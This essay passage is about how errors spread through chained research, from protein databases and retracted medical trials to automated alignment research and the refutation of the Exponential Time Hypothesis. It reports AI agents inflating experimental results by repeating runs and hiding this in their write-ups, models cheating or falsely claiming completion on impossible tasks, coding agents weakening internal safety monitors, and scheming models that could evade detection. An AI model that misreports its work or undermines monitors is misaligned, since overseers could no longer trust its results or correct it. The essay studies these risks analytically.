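One response was to record where each annotation came from. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do, attaches an *evidence code* to each annotation. "Inferred from Direct Assay", for example, means that someone tested the function in an experiment. Users can then search for tested proteins only. The codes describe the type of evidence but not its strength.

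Evidence codes also make it possible to forbid inferences from inferences. Under the Gene Ontology's guidelines, a curator who infers a function from sequence similarity should start from a protein with experimental evidence. In the simple model, this rule limits chains to one copy. Schnoes and colleagues also recommend annotating a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows. If a sequence clearly belongs to a superfamily but not to any one family, its entry should name only the superfamily. This would have prevented most of the errors they found, but it would have left many proteins with only a vague description.

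It is unclear how much these measures have reduced errors. Comparisons of successive Gene Ontology releases suggest that automated annotations have become more reliable and are now about as good as those curators infer without experimental evidence. Swiss-Prot's low error rates are the best evidence for manual review, but they exaggerate its effect because curators tend to choose well-studied proteins.

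Even reviewed entries can keep an error for decades. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) describes a group of enzymes that had been in the wrong class for about 20 years and 90 database releases. Experiments had shown the right reaction, and several papers had described it correctly, but nobody had submitted a sequence with the right classification to the databases. A Swiss-Prot curator writing the entry for the *E. coli* version followed the published paper on other details but assigned the wrong class despite the paper's evidence against it, probably because a related entry already had that class.

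Correcting a wrong annotation doesn't necessarily correct the copies made from it. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains that records seldom show which other records they depend on, so updates often fail to reach the dependent records. GenBank NR is also harder to correct because it is an archive whose annotations belong to the people who submitted them. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the wrong entries they had found there, three had been corrected, one had lost its annotation, and 107 still had the same wrong function. In the cumulative knowledge process, finding an error at least removes the results on the path that led to it, but in these databases that often doesn't happen.

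Corrections can spread when software recomputes annotations from their sources. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) describes a method that put one protein in the wrong enzyme class because the Swiss-Prot entry for a similar protein was wrong, although the publication behind that entry gave the right class. After the researchers corrected the entry, the same method classified the first protein correctly.

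UniProt now also uses a language model, ProtNLM, to name proteins. *Biocuration Insights* cautions that curators need to validate such predictions, which they can do for only a small fraction of 200 million entries. A model that learns from existing annotations can also repeat their errors, leaving no record of which entries the errors came from.

### How far the comparison holds

A copied annotation usually has one source and repeats its claim, while a theorem or data analysis makes a new claim and usually needs several premises. Research that relies on several unverified premises at each step could therefore accumulate errors faster than these databases did, even with the same error rate per step. Copied annotations are also easier to verify in one respect. Because they make the same claim, an experiment on one protein is evidence about all the similar proteins with that label, whereas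 checking one theorem reveals little about the other theorems that use the same lemma.

However, using a research result often tests it, whereas software can copy a wrong annotation a thousand times without anything failing, because copying doesn't depend on what the protein does. Protein databases are therefore a better guide to analyses that agents reuse without any external test than to code or formal proofs.

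Annotation software also improved more slowly than AI agents are improving now. The error rate rose between 1993 and 2005 even though methods improved, which is a reason to doubt that better tools will offset longer chains without more checking. But if agents' error rates keep falling as fast as their time horizons suggest, automated research could avoid the same rise in errors, at least for errors that the tests behind those horizons can detect.

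## Alignment research, where verification is slow

*Alignment* research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers use its results to decide whether a model is safe to train or release, so an error can do far more harm than a wrong label in a protein database. Researchers can test some of these results in an afternoon, but others may not be decisively tested until somebody relies on them.

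### Quick results and slow ones

Researchers can rerun an experiment on a current model or measure how often it lies in answer to a set of questions, but they can't do either with a model that doesn't exist yet. If a training method makes today's model honest, that is some evidence that it will work on a more capable successor. But the successor might respond differently to the same training, or behave well only when it recognizes a test.

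In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute draw a related distinction between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, because the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but others are troublesome because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of these troublesome tasks, because nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead measure a proxy and judge how much it reveals.

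A common proxy comes from *weak-to-strong* experiments, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are. Researchers score a training method by the share of the performance gap it recovers,

(P − W) / (S − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and P is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 81%, the method recovers 70% of the gap. A program can compute this in moments, because the experimenters have the correct labels. Whether the same method would work when people supervise a system they can't follow is a much harder question, and nobody has correct labels for it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents already work on the quick half of this problem, improving methods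 against metrics that people designed.

The two-rate model's assumption that more reviewers mean more verified results fails for the slow results. Suppose a fifth of the example field's 100 monthly results can't be settled until the next AI model exists, and a new one appears every six months. Then 120 unsettled results accumulate before each new model, however many reviewers the field has. If AI multiplied both output and checking capacity by ten, reviewers would check the same share of the quick results as before, but 1,200 slow ones would accumulate. Chains of these results would also keep growing until the new model arrived, as with any slow check.

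Releasing models more often would reduce the number of results awaiting verification, but researchers would have less time to think about each one. A new model also settles a question only if a failure is visible, and a method that taught the model to hide its aims would look like a success.

### The worry about delegating it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks developers have a real chance of automating this research safely, but could fail in many ways. He is particularly interested in the risk that people will be unable to evaluate the research they receive.

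Bowkis and colleagues develop this into a detailed argument. They suppose that the research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't *scheming*. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The researchers assume that the agents don't sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since developers would at least know they had failed. They argue that the assessment could still be confidently wrong.

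A conclusion that rests on a chain of results could be wrong because individual results are wrong. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is about. If agents also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric affects every later result optimized against it.

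The assessment could also be wrong even if every individual result is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. As an invented example, suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten tests all come out reassuring. Each test would always come out reassuring if the model were safe, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten tests would come out reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, roughly a hundred times as high, and another thousand papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

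So a large volume of automated research may add much less evidence than it seems to. It also makes the shared assumptions harder to find, since correlations among a thousand papers are more complicated than among ten. Developers could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, but they would have to trust its selection.

Science has often survived bad judgment because later work corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, a medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Being wrong about the ether for decades did little harm, but developers who wrongly judge a model safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

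A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment research with *capabilities* research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. Capabilities research can be tested fairly objectively, by revenue and later by the output of chips and electricity, and its researchers can recover from failure and try again. Alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgment and may not allow a second attempt. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that handing alignment research over to AI might seem fine at first, which would make it easy to become complacent.

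### What supporters can answer

Much alignment work is ordinary engineering. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many of its tasks consist of writing and debugging code, using computing power and getting good training data. Mistakes in this work often show up quickly. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating the research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. He proposes doing a huge amount of it first and using the results to help automate the rest safely.

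This is the most promising reply, because quick research can find faster ways to answer slow questions. If researchers could reliably read a model's objectives from its internal workings, they could measure what they must now infer from behavior. But they would still have to verify that the method works on a more capable model, which is slow. Carlsmith's plan therefore succeeds to the extent that a few well-tested methods can replace many separate judgments.

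Empirical research doesn't always have a good check either. *Autonomous Research Agents* classified nine systems as running a closed research loop without people. Seven only reran experiments mechanically, and an eighth reportedly did more, but without an external check. Only the ninth had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

Supporters also argue that checking research is easier than producing it. This is true of a formal proof with a short statement, and often of an experiment that others can rerun. It is less clear for a judgment such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, because a reviewer has to weigh the same considerations as the author. The alignment results for which the argument is doubtful are mostly those that are slow to verify.

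AI might help with these judgments too. *Scalable oversight* methods let people supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. In *debate*, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person can decide it by judging a single crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a question up this way is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they see two obstacles. Experts will still disagree about some parts. The answers must also be recombined, which is simple for a deductive argument but not for a set of probabilities that depend on the same assumptions. In the ten-paper example, a person could judge every paper correctly and still be wrong about the model by a factor of a hundred.

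One of their own proposals would reduce how much people have to judge. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. To score these studies, a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then check a small set of results carefully. However, the score wouldn't show whether the original conclusions were true, because an agent could predict a false conclusion just as well.

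The argument against delegation is also weaker when agents are compared with human researchers, who can't test a method on a future model any sooner and make correlated mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons why agents' errors might be harder to find, but they claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human work. Nobody seems to have measured the difference. Having humans do the work would slow it down, and alignment could fall further behind if AI continued to accelerate everything else.

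The disagreement depends heavily on whether dangerous failures will first appear in small, recoverable forms. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or behave in obviously deceptive ways. If that continues, developers can learn from mistakes and correct them, much as other engineers do. But misalignment may stop being easy to catch as models surpass the people who check them.

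### When one generation helps to align the next

Delegation also creates a chain that other fields don't have, which Bowkis and colleagues describe as a sequence of agents. People and copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1 and assess whether it is safe. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan starts from an Agent 0 that isn't scheming, and supporters of the plan hope each model will be only slightly more capable than the one that helped align it.

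The assessment of Agent N+1 supports all of that agent's later work that isn't independently checked, including its research on unrelated questions. If developers discovered that the assessment was wrong, they would have reason to doubt all of that work, whereas an error in an ordinary theorem casts doubt only on the results that use it.

Suppose that after each sound generation, developers have a 2% chance of approving an unsafe successor. The first ten successors are then all safe about 82% of the time. Making the steps smaller helps only if it reduces the risk of each step by a larger factor than it increases the number of steps. Twenty steps with a 1% risk give the same 82%, while twenty steps with a 0.5% risk give 90%. Nobody knows how quickly the risk falls as the steps get smaller, so it is still an assumption that smaller steps would help.

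Finding failures along the way matters at least as much. Let ε be the chance of approving an unsafe model after a safe one, and suppose an unsafe generation leads to another unless developers find and repair the problem, which they do with chance d. In the long run, the share of generations that are unsafe without anyone knowing is

ε / (ε + d).

With ε at 2%, this is about 4% if developers have a 50% chance of finding the problem in each generation, and 29% if they have a 5% chance. The calculation optimistically assumes that an unsafe model does no irreversible harm before someone finds the problem. A scheming model might also try to keep d low.

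AI companies have begun to build this kind of chain, at least for capabilities. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents can also affect the tools that developers use to judge later models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes an incident report of October 20, 2026, in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. OpenAI found the problem, but if nobody had, models monitored with those safeguards could have looked safer than they were.

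### Agents attempt a research project

To estimate how many errors in alignment research go undetected, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the agents don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends. The research group Epoch AI has done this for ordinary machine learning, as Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

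The researchers chose a recent paper on SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two agents that had never seen the paper, running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and analyze the results without help.

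Fable's technique gave no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably and seemed to copy earlier methods. Owen and Bye lowered that figure to 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding gains that didn't come from a real method.

Both agents had reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If random variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable's report mentioned this only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol's left it out. Both reports also described their techniques at length without making clear that the techniques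 were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

People caught the inflated claims here because they had the transcripts, the code and a known result to compare with, but they had to check everything by hand. A reader with only Sol's report could not have learned about the repeated runs. An alignment researcher who chose a training method based on such a result would be relying on a gain that was partly or wholly due to chance.

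The experiment can't show how often this happens. It covered one problem, and the models were at least a generation old by December. Newer models that probably remembered the SDPO paper still didn't match its result, so both having an idea and carrying it out were difficult. Owen and Bye also can't know about errors they missed.

Agents may be especially likely to misreport work on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with deliberately impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. The testers could tell that any apparent success was false because they knew the tasks were impossible, but someone who asks an agent for a method that guarantees honesty may not know whether one exists.

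### Grading by hand

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models eleven tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the output against the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

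In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake could easily occur in safety research, where it could hide misbehavior. If 22% of the runs in a safety test don't finish and the researcher counts them as good behavior, a model that misbehaves in 10% of the finished runs will have a reported rate of 7.8%. That figure wouldn't look suspicious, and rerunning the experiment with the same settings would produce a similar one.

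In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks mostly contain questions that are easy to grade, so they can miss differences that matter in open-ended research. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's work analyzing a data center.

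The graders found every shortcoming that counts in these scores, and some, such as a cluttered chart, are obvious to anyone, so the missing 18% or 35% isn't a rate of undetected errors. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is more worrying for automated checking. Researchers who let the models choose between competing safety arguments might keep the worse one.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

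OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also published in November, covers work that OpenAI researchers gave to agents. The table shows estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention, as reported by EconoTimes.

| Research task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
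| monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| writing code that runs models for users | not given | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The wide range between tasks is also a reason not to apply one success rate to all research. Code that runs models for users is fairly easy to test, yet agents seldom finished it unaided, so an easily checked task can still be hard to do. None of the four figures covers the judgments about future models that make alignment slow to verify.

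When a person steps in, someone has at least looked at the work. The hidden errors that matter for later research are in the tasks that agents finished alone, and the success rates don't measure how many there are. If one in ten of those tasks contained an unnoticed error, the number of hidden errors per 100 delegated tasks of two to four hours would have doubled between March and October, from 2.3 to 4.6. More unaided success increases output, but it also means that people have looked closely at less of the work they use.

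OpenAI's September report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, according to The Rundown AI. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt, such a chart shows 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Few attempts to fix a program may stay in doubt for long, but claims about how a future model will behave usually end in doubt. A success rate that excludes uncertain outcomes therefore covers only the part of alignment research that is easiest to verify.

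## Choosing what to check and limiting what may be built on

When checks are slow or scarce, as they are in much of alignment research, a field can still choose which results to check first and how far people may build on unchecked ones.

### Checking the results with the most dependents

Suppose ten results appear in alphabetical order, and the field can afford to check three of them.

| Result | Builds on | Later results that rely on it |
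|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 8 |
| B | A | 5 |
| C | A | 1 |
| D | B | 2 |
| E | B | 1 |
| F | C | 0 |
| G | D | 0 |
| H | D | 0 |
| I | E | 0 |
| J | nothing | 0 |

The last column adds up to 17 dependencies. Checking A, B and D, which have the most dependents, covers 15 of them, while checking three results at random covers 5.1 on average. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check always finds and repairs the mistake, about 2.4 of the ten results are false with no checks, 1.8 with random checks and 0.9 with checks on A, B and D. Checking the oldest results first would do almost as well here, since A, B and C cover 14 dependencies.

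Counting dependents ignores how likely each result is to be wrong. The benefit of checking a result is roughly the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the number of results the error would spoil, including the result itself. If A and B each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the benefit is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. But if eight later uses have tested A so well that its chance of being wrong is 1%, the benefit of checking it drops to 0.09, and A moves from first to last in priority.

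This rule also delays checking a result until others have built on it, because a new result has no dependents. And because the checked results aren't a random sample, their error rate is weak evidence about the rest, so the field would still need random audits.

Zong and Zhang propose a fuller priority score for matching checkers to claims. It multiplies the checker's competence and independence, the claim's uncertainty and neglectedness, the consequences of the claim being true or false, and how much the check would add, then divides by the expected cost. These factors are sensible, but nobody has yet measured them for this purpose. If each of the seven estimates is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the score is typically off by a factor of about six. It could separate a crucial lemma from a trivial one, but not rank two similar lemmas.

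### Limiting unverified depth

A field could also forbid people to build on more than D unverified steps. Without a limit, a chain with cycle time c gets δ/c results ahead of its checks if each check starts immediately and takes time δ. If D is smaller than that, work on a new result can't start until the result D + 1 places back has passed, so the chain advances by

(D + 1) / (δ + c)

results per unit of time. For a fast chain, this is roughly D steps per checking delay. An agent that produces a result every hour, with reviews that take three days, would make 720 results in a thirty-day month. With a limit of five it would make about 59.

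The loss of sound results is smaller, because a fast chain wastes more work. If 2% of steps are wrong, an error occurs once in 50 steps on average. By the time a check catches it, the chain has added D more results, which must all be discarded. So on average, 49 of every 50 + D results are sound. The table assumes that checks are perfect and that the agent restarts from the last sound result.

| Limit on unverified steps | Sound results a month | Share of results that are sound |
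|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 | 98% |
| 5 | about 55 | 89% |
| 20 | about 160 | 70% |
| none | about 290 | 40% |

The unlimited chain still produces the largest number of sound results, so a depth limit slows real progress as well as error. The limit helps people who use a result before its check is finished. A strict limit makes little sense if an agent is only exploring and nobody else relies on its output, because the discarded work wastes little more than computing time. But a 40% share of sound results is far too low if developers use the results to decide whether to release a model.

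This supports the approach of Celik and Al-Hashimi, who would leave exploration unrestricted and put "decision gates" before consequential steps. Research passes a gate only when someone has checked the claims the next stage needs, or an accountable person explicitly accepts the risk of skipping the check. The exception lets urgent work continue, but people who face a three-day wait may use it routinely.

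Mo proposes similar checkpoints, including one that stops agents after a fixed number of experiments or computing hours. She would also oversee agents less closely in fields where people have tested them extensively. The arithmetic supports this, since an agent with half the error rate can be given about twice the depth limit and still produce the same share of sound results.

Authors could get around a depth limit by merging ten steps into one large result and counting it as a single step. Even without such merging, if every result has two premises, a limit of five still allows up to 62 unverified ancestors. A depth limit also doesn't limit the size of the unverified stock. If the load is above 1 and checkers take the oldest results first, the wait for a check keeps growing, so chains at the limit slow almost to a halt unless checkers give them priority.

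### Limiting output

Submission caps and fees act on the production rate instead. In the earlier example field, with 1,000 results and 80 checks a month, a cap would have to cut output by 92% to stop the stock of unverified results from growing. It would also do little to shorten long chains. If each new result builds on the newest one and cycles are ten times shorter than before, halving the number of agents lowers the unverified depth after a year only from 110 to about 101. An agent could also build a long chain in private and submit only the last result.

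A fee could pay for checks as well as discourage weak submissions. In the same field, 920 results a month go unchecked, so a fee on every submission equal to 92% of the cost of a check would cover the shortfall. This works only if there are enough qualified people to hire as checkers. The fee would also be a small expense for an AI company but a serious one for an independent mathematician.

A narrower limit on output is already in force. Ma reports that in October 2025 arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before it accepts them, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write. This protects arXiv's readers, but it moves the checking to journals and conferences without increasing the amount of checking done.

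A group of theoretical computer scientists wants to limit how much output is rewarded in hiring. Their statement, which Lance Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), recommends that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Researchers would then gain less by splitting their work into many small papers. But the recommendation gives companies no reason to publish less, because it only affects academic hiring.

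### When theorems state what they assume

If a field can't stop people from building on unverified claims, it can require them to state which claims they used. Complexity theorists, who study how much computing time problems need, have done this for decades.

3-SAT is a central problem in complexity theory. It asks whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Nobody could prove it, but researchers used it to show that many other problems must be hard if it holds. Their theorems began "if ETH is true", so readers could see the unproven premise.

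In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered algorithm that is faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) allows. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that "hundreds if not thousands" of published lower bounds rely on ETH. All of them lost their support at once, and readers could identify them by the words "if ETH is true".

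The theorems remained correct, because a statement of the form "if P, then Q" doesn't become false when P does. The refutation also didn't show that the other problems are easy. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm gives no improvement for the traveling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

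Another refutation that month concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), counts roughly 15 to 20 problems that are *equivalent* to 3SUM, meaning that a substantially faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for all. An algorithm with a running time of about n^1.9992 therefore refuted the conjectured limits for all of these problems. A good label records whether a result is equivalent to its premise or only implied by it, because refuting the premise also refutes an equivalent result but leaves an implied one open.

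Repairs also came quickly, and by November Brunner and colleagues had shown that many of the lost bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. The hypothesis implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The table compares what the two hypotheses imply about the exponent in the running time, where n is the number of points in the graph.

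| Problem | Exponent under ETH | Exponent under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| color a graph with three colors | at least about n | above every power of n below 1 |
| find a loop through every point of a planar graph | at least about √n | above every power of n below 1/2 |
| map one graph onto another so that connected points stay connected | at least about n log n | above every power of n below 1 |

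The last bound lost the most, because the weaker hypothesis is insensitive to logarithmic factors. Brunner and colleagues could treat so many results together because each original proof included an explicit translation from 3-SAT. They proved one general theorem that converts the size of such a translation into a new bound. The published proofs thus gave enough detail to base each conclusion on a different premise, which a list of dependencies alone would not have done.

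Some results are harder to rescue. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that many questions about whether known algorithms are optimal are open again. For its own problem, connecting points with the shortest possible network, it is still unclear which surviving hypothesis could replace a stronger version of ETH. In response to the refutations, *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) states the assumption behind each conditional bound instead of invoking ETH.

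Labels don't keep chains short. Researchers went on building on ETH for 27 years, and the label may even have encouraged them by making this respectable. They had a good reason, since, as *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) explains, a hypothesis that blocks progress on many problems shows researchers where to concentrate. Working on such hypotheses first is another way to give priority to whatever has the most dependents, although people tried for decades to settle ETH before AI did.

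ETH was also unusually easy to label because it was a single famous assumption that everyone knew was unproven. An ordinary result might need a long list of assumptions. With two random premises per result and a load of 10, the list would average 18 entries, and few people would read it. Authors also can't label an assumption they don't know they are making, such as a faulty lemma that everybody believes.

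Some labels describe the result itself. The preprint server Hexagon marks Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) as primarily AI-generated and says that people understand "some parts" of it. This helps readers of the paper, but a later paper can cite the algorithm without repeating the warning.

### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

In medicine, conclusions can circulate without the conditions they depend on. Doctors rely on *systematic reviews*, which gather all the trials of a treatment and often pool their results in a *meta-analysis*. If a journal later retracts one of the trials, the pooled result may change.

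In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted trials, which had been cited 82,398 times, and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from these trials. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

| Effect of leaving out the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
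|---|---|
| the pooled effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| the result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| the size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most conclusions therefore held after a premise was removed, especially when a meta-analysis included many other trials. But 68 reviews had seriously distorted conclusions, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews.

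These totals combine reviews from before and after the retractions. Half of the trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before journals retracted them, so some reviewers could not have known about the retractions. The failure to correct reviews afterward is harder to excuse. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

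The dependencies were public, since a systematic review lists the trials it includes, and anyone can download the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers. But a guideline typically repeats the review's conclusion without the condition that those trials are sound, so a doctor who hears of a retraction can't tell which recommendations it affects. Reviewers could partly fix this by reporting how the pooled result changes when they leave out each trial in turn.

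Checking trials before pooling them can work better. In an update of a review of ivermectin for COVID-19, the reviewers first checked each trial's registration, ethics approval and plausibility. This screen excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials and materially changed the conclusions. It worked much like a decision gate, but it added work for the reviewers and risked excluding sound trials with poor paperwork.

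### Recording dependencies

Several groups have proposed systems that would send a correction to everything it affects.

| Proposal | What a correction would do | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Mo's workflow records | flag every later analysis and conclusion for review | engineers use related tools to track machine-learning experiments, but no major journal requires such records |
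| Celik and Al-Hashimi's research map | send dependent claims back to review | not yet tested |
| Zong and Zhang's community verification layer | show which checks applied to an earlier version | not yet tested |
| Ma's argument graphs | show which claims the corrected part supports | a working prototype, with no test of whether it helps reviewers |

The best-tested system is the blueprint software for Lean, which inspired Ma's prototype. Mathematicians used it to divide the formal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture among many contributors, including non-experts. This success may not carry over to other fields, because most have no test like Lean's for whether each piece is finished.

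Some evidence suggests that detailed records help people find errors. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI systems that write research papers, which found problems such as favorably chosen benchmarks and overlap between training and test data. Readers could easily miss these problems in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the code and logs to detect them. But records that expose errors within one project don't by themselves carry corrections to other projects.

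Such a system would have to record nearly every dependency. If each dependency has a 95% chance of being recorded, a correction has only a 60% chance of reaching a result ten steps away along a single chain, and a 21% chance at thirty steps. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents record dependencies automatically and people confirm them, but confirming them takes some of the same scarce time as checking results.

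A complete record could instead flag too many results. In the earlier model of a field with 10,000 results, each with two random premises, about two-fifths of the results rest on the 100th. Correcting it would flag about 4,000 others, which would take more than four years to review at 80 a month. Most of the flags might be false alarms, since a later result may not use the part that changed.

The record therefore needs enough detail to dismiss flags with little effort. Ma's graphs, for example, show whether premises support a claim only together or separately, so a claim with a second, independent argument could keep its status if the first fails. In formal mathematics, the compiler can recheck all 4,000 proofs without human help. In other fields, authors could state in advance how much a premise may change before their conclusion fails. A correction within that limit would then need no review.
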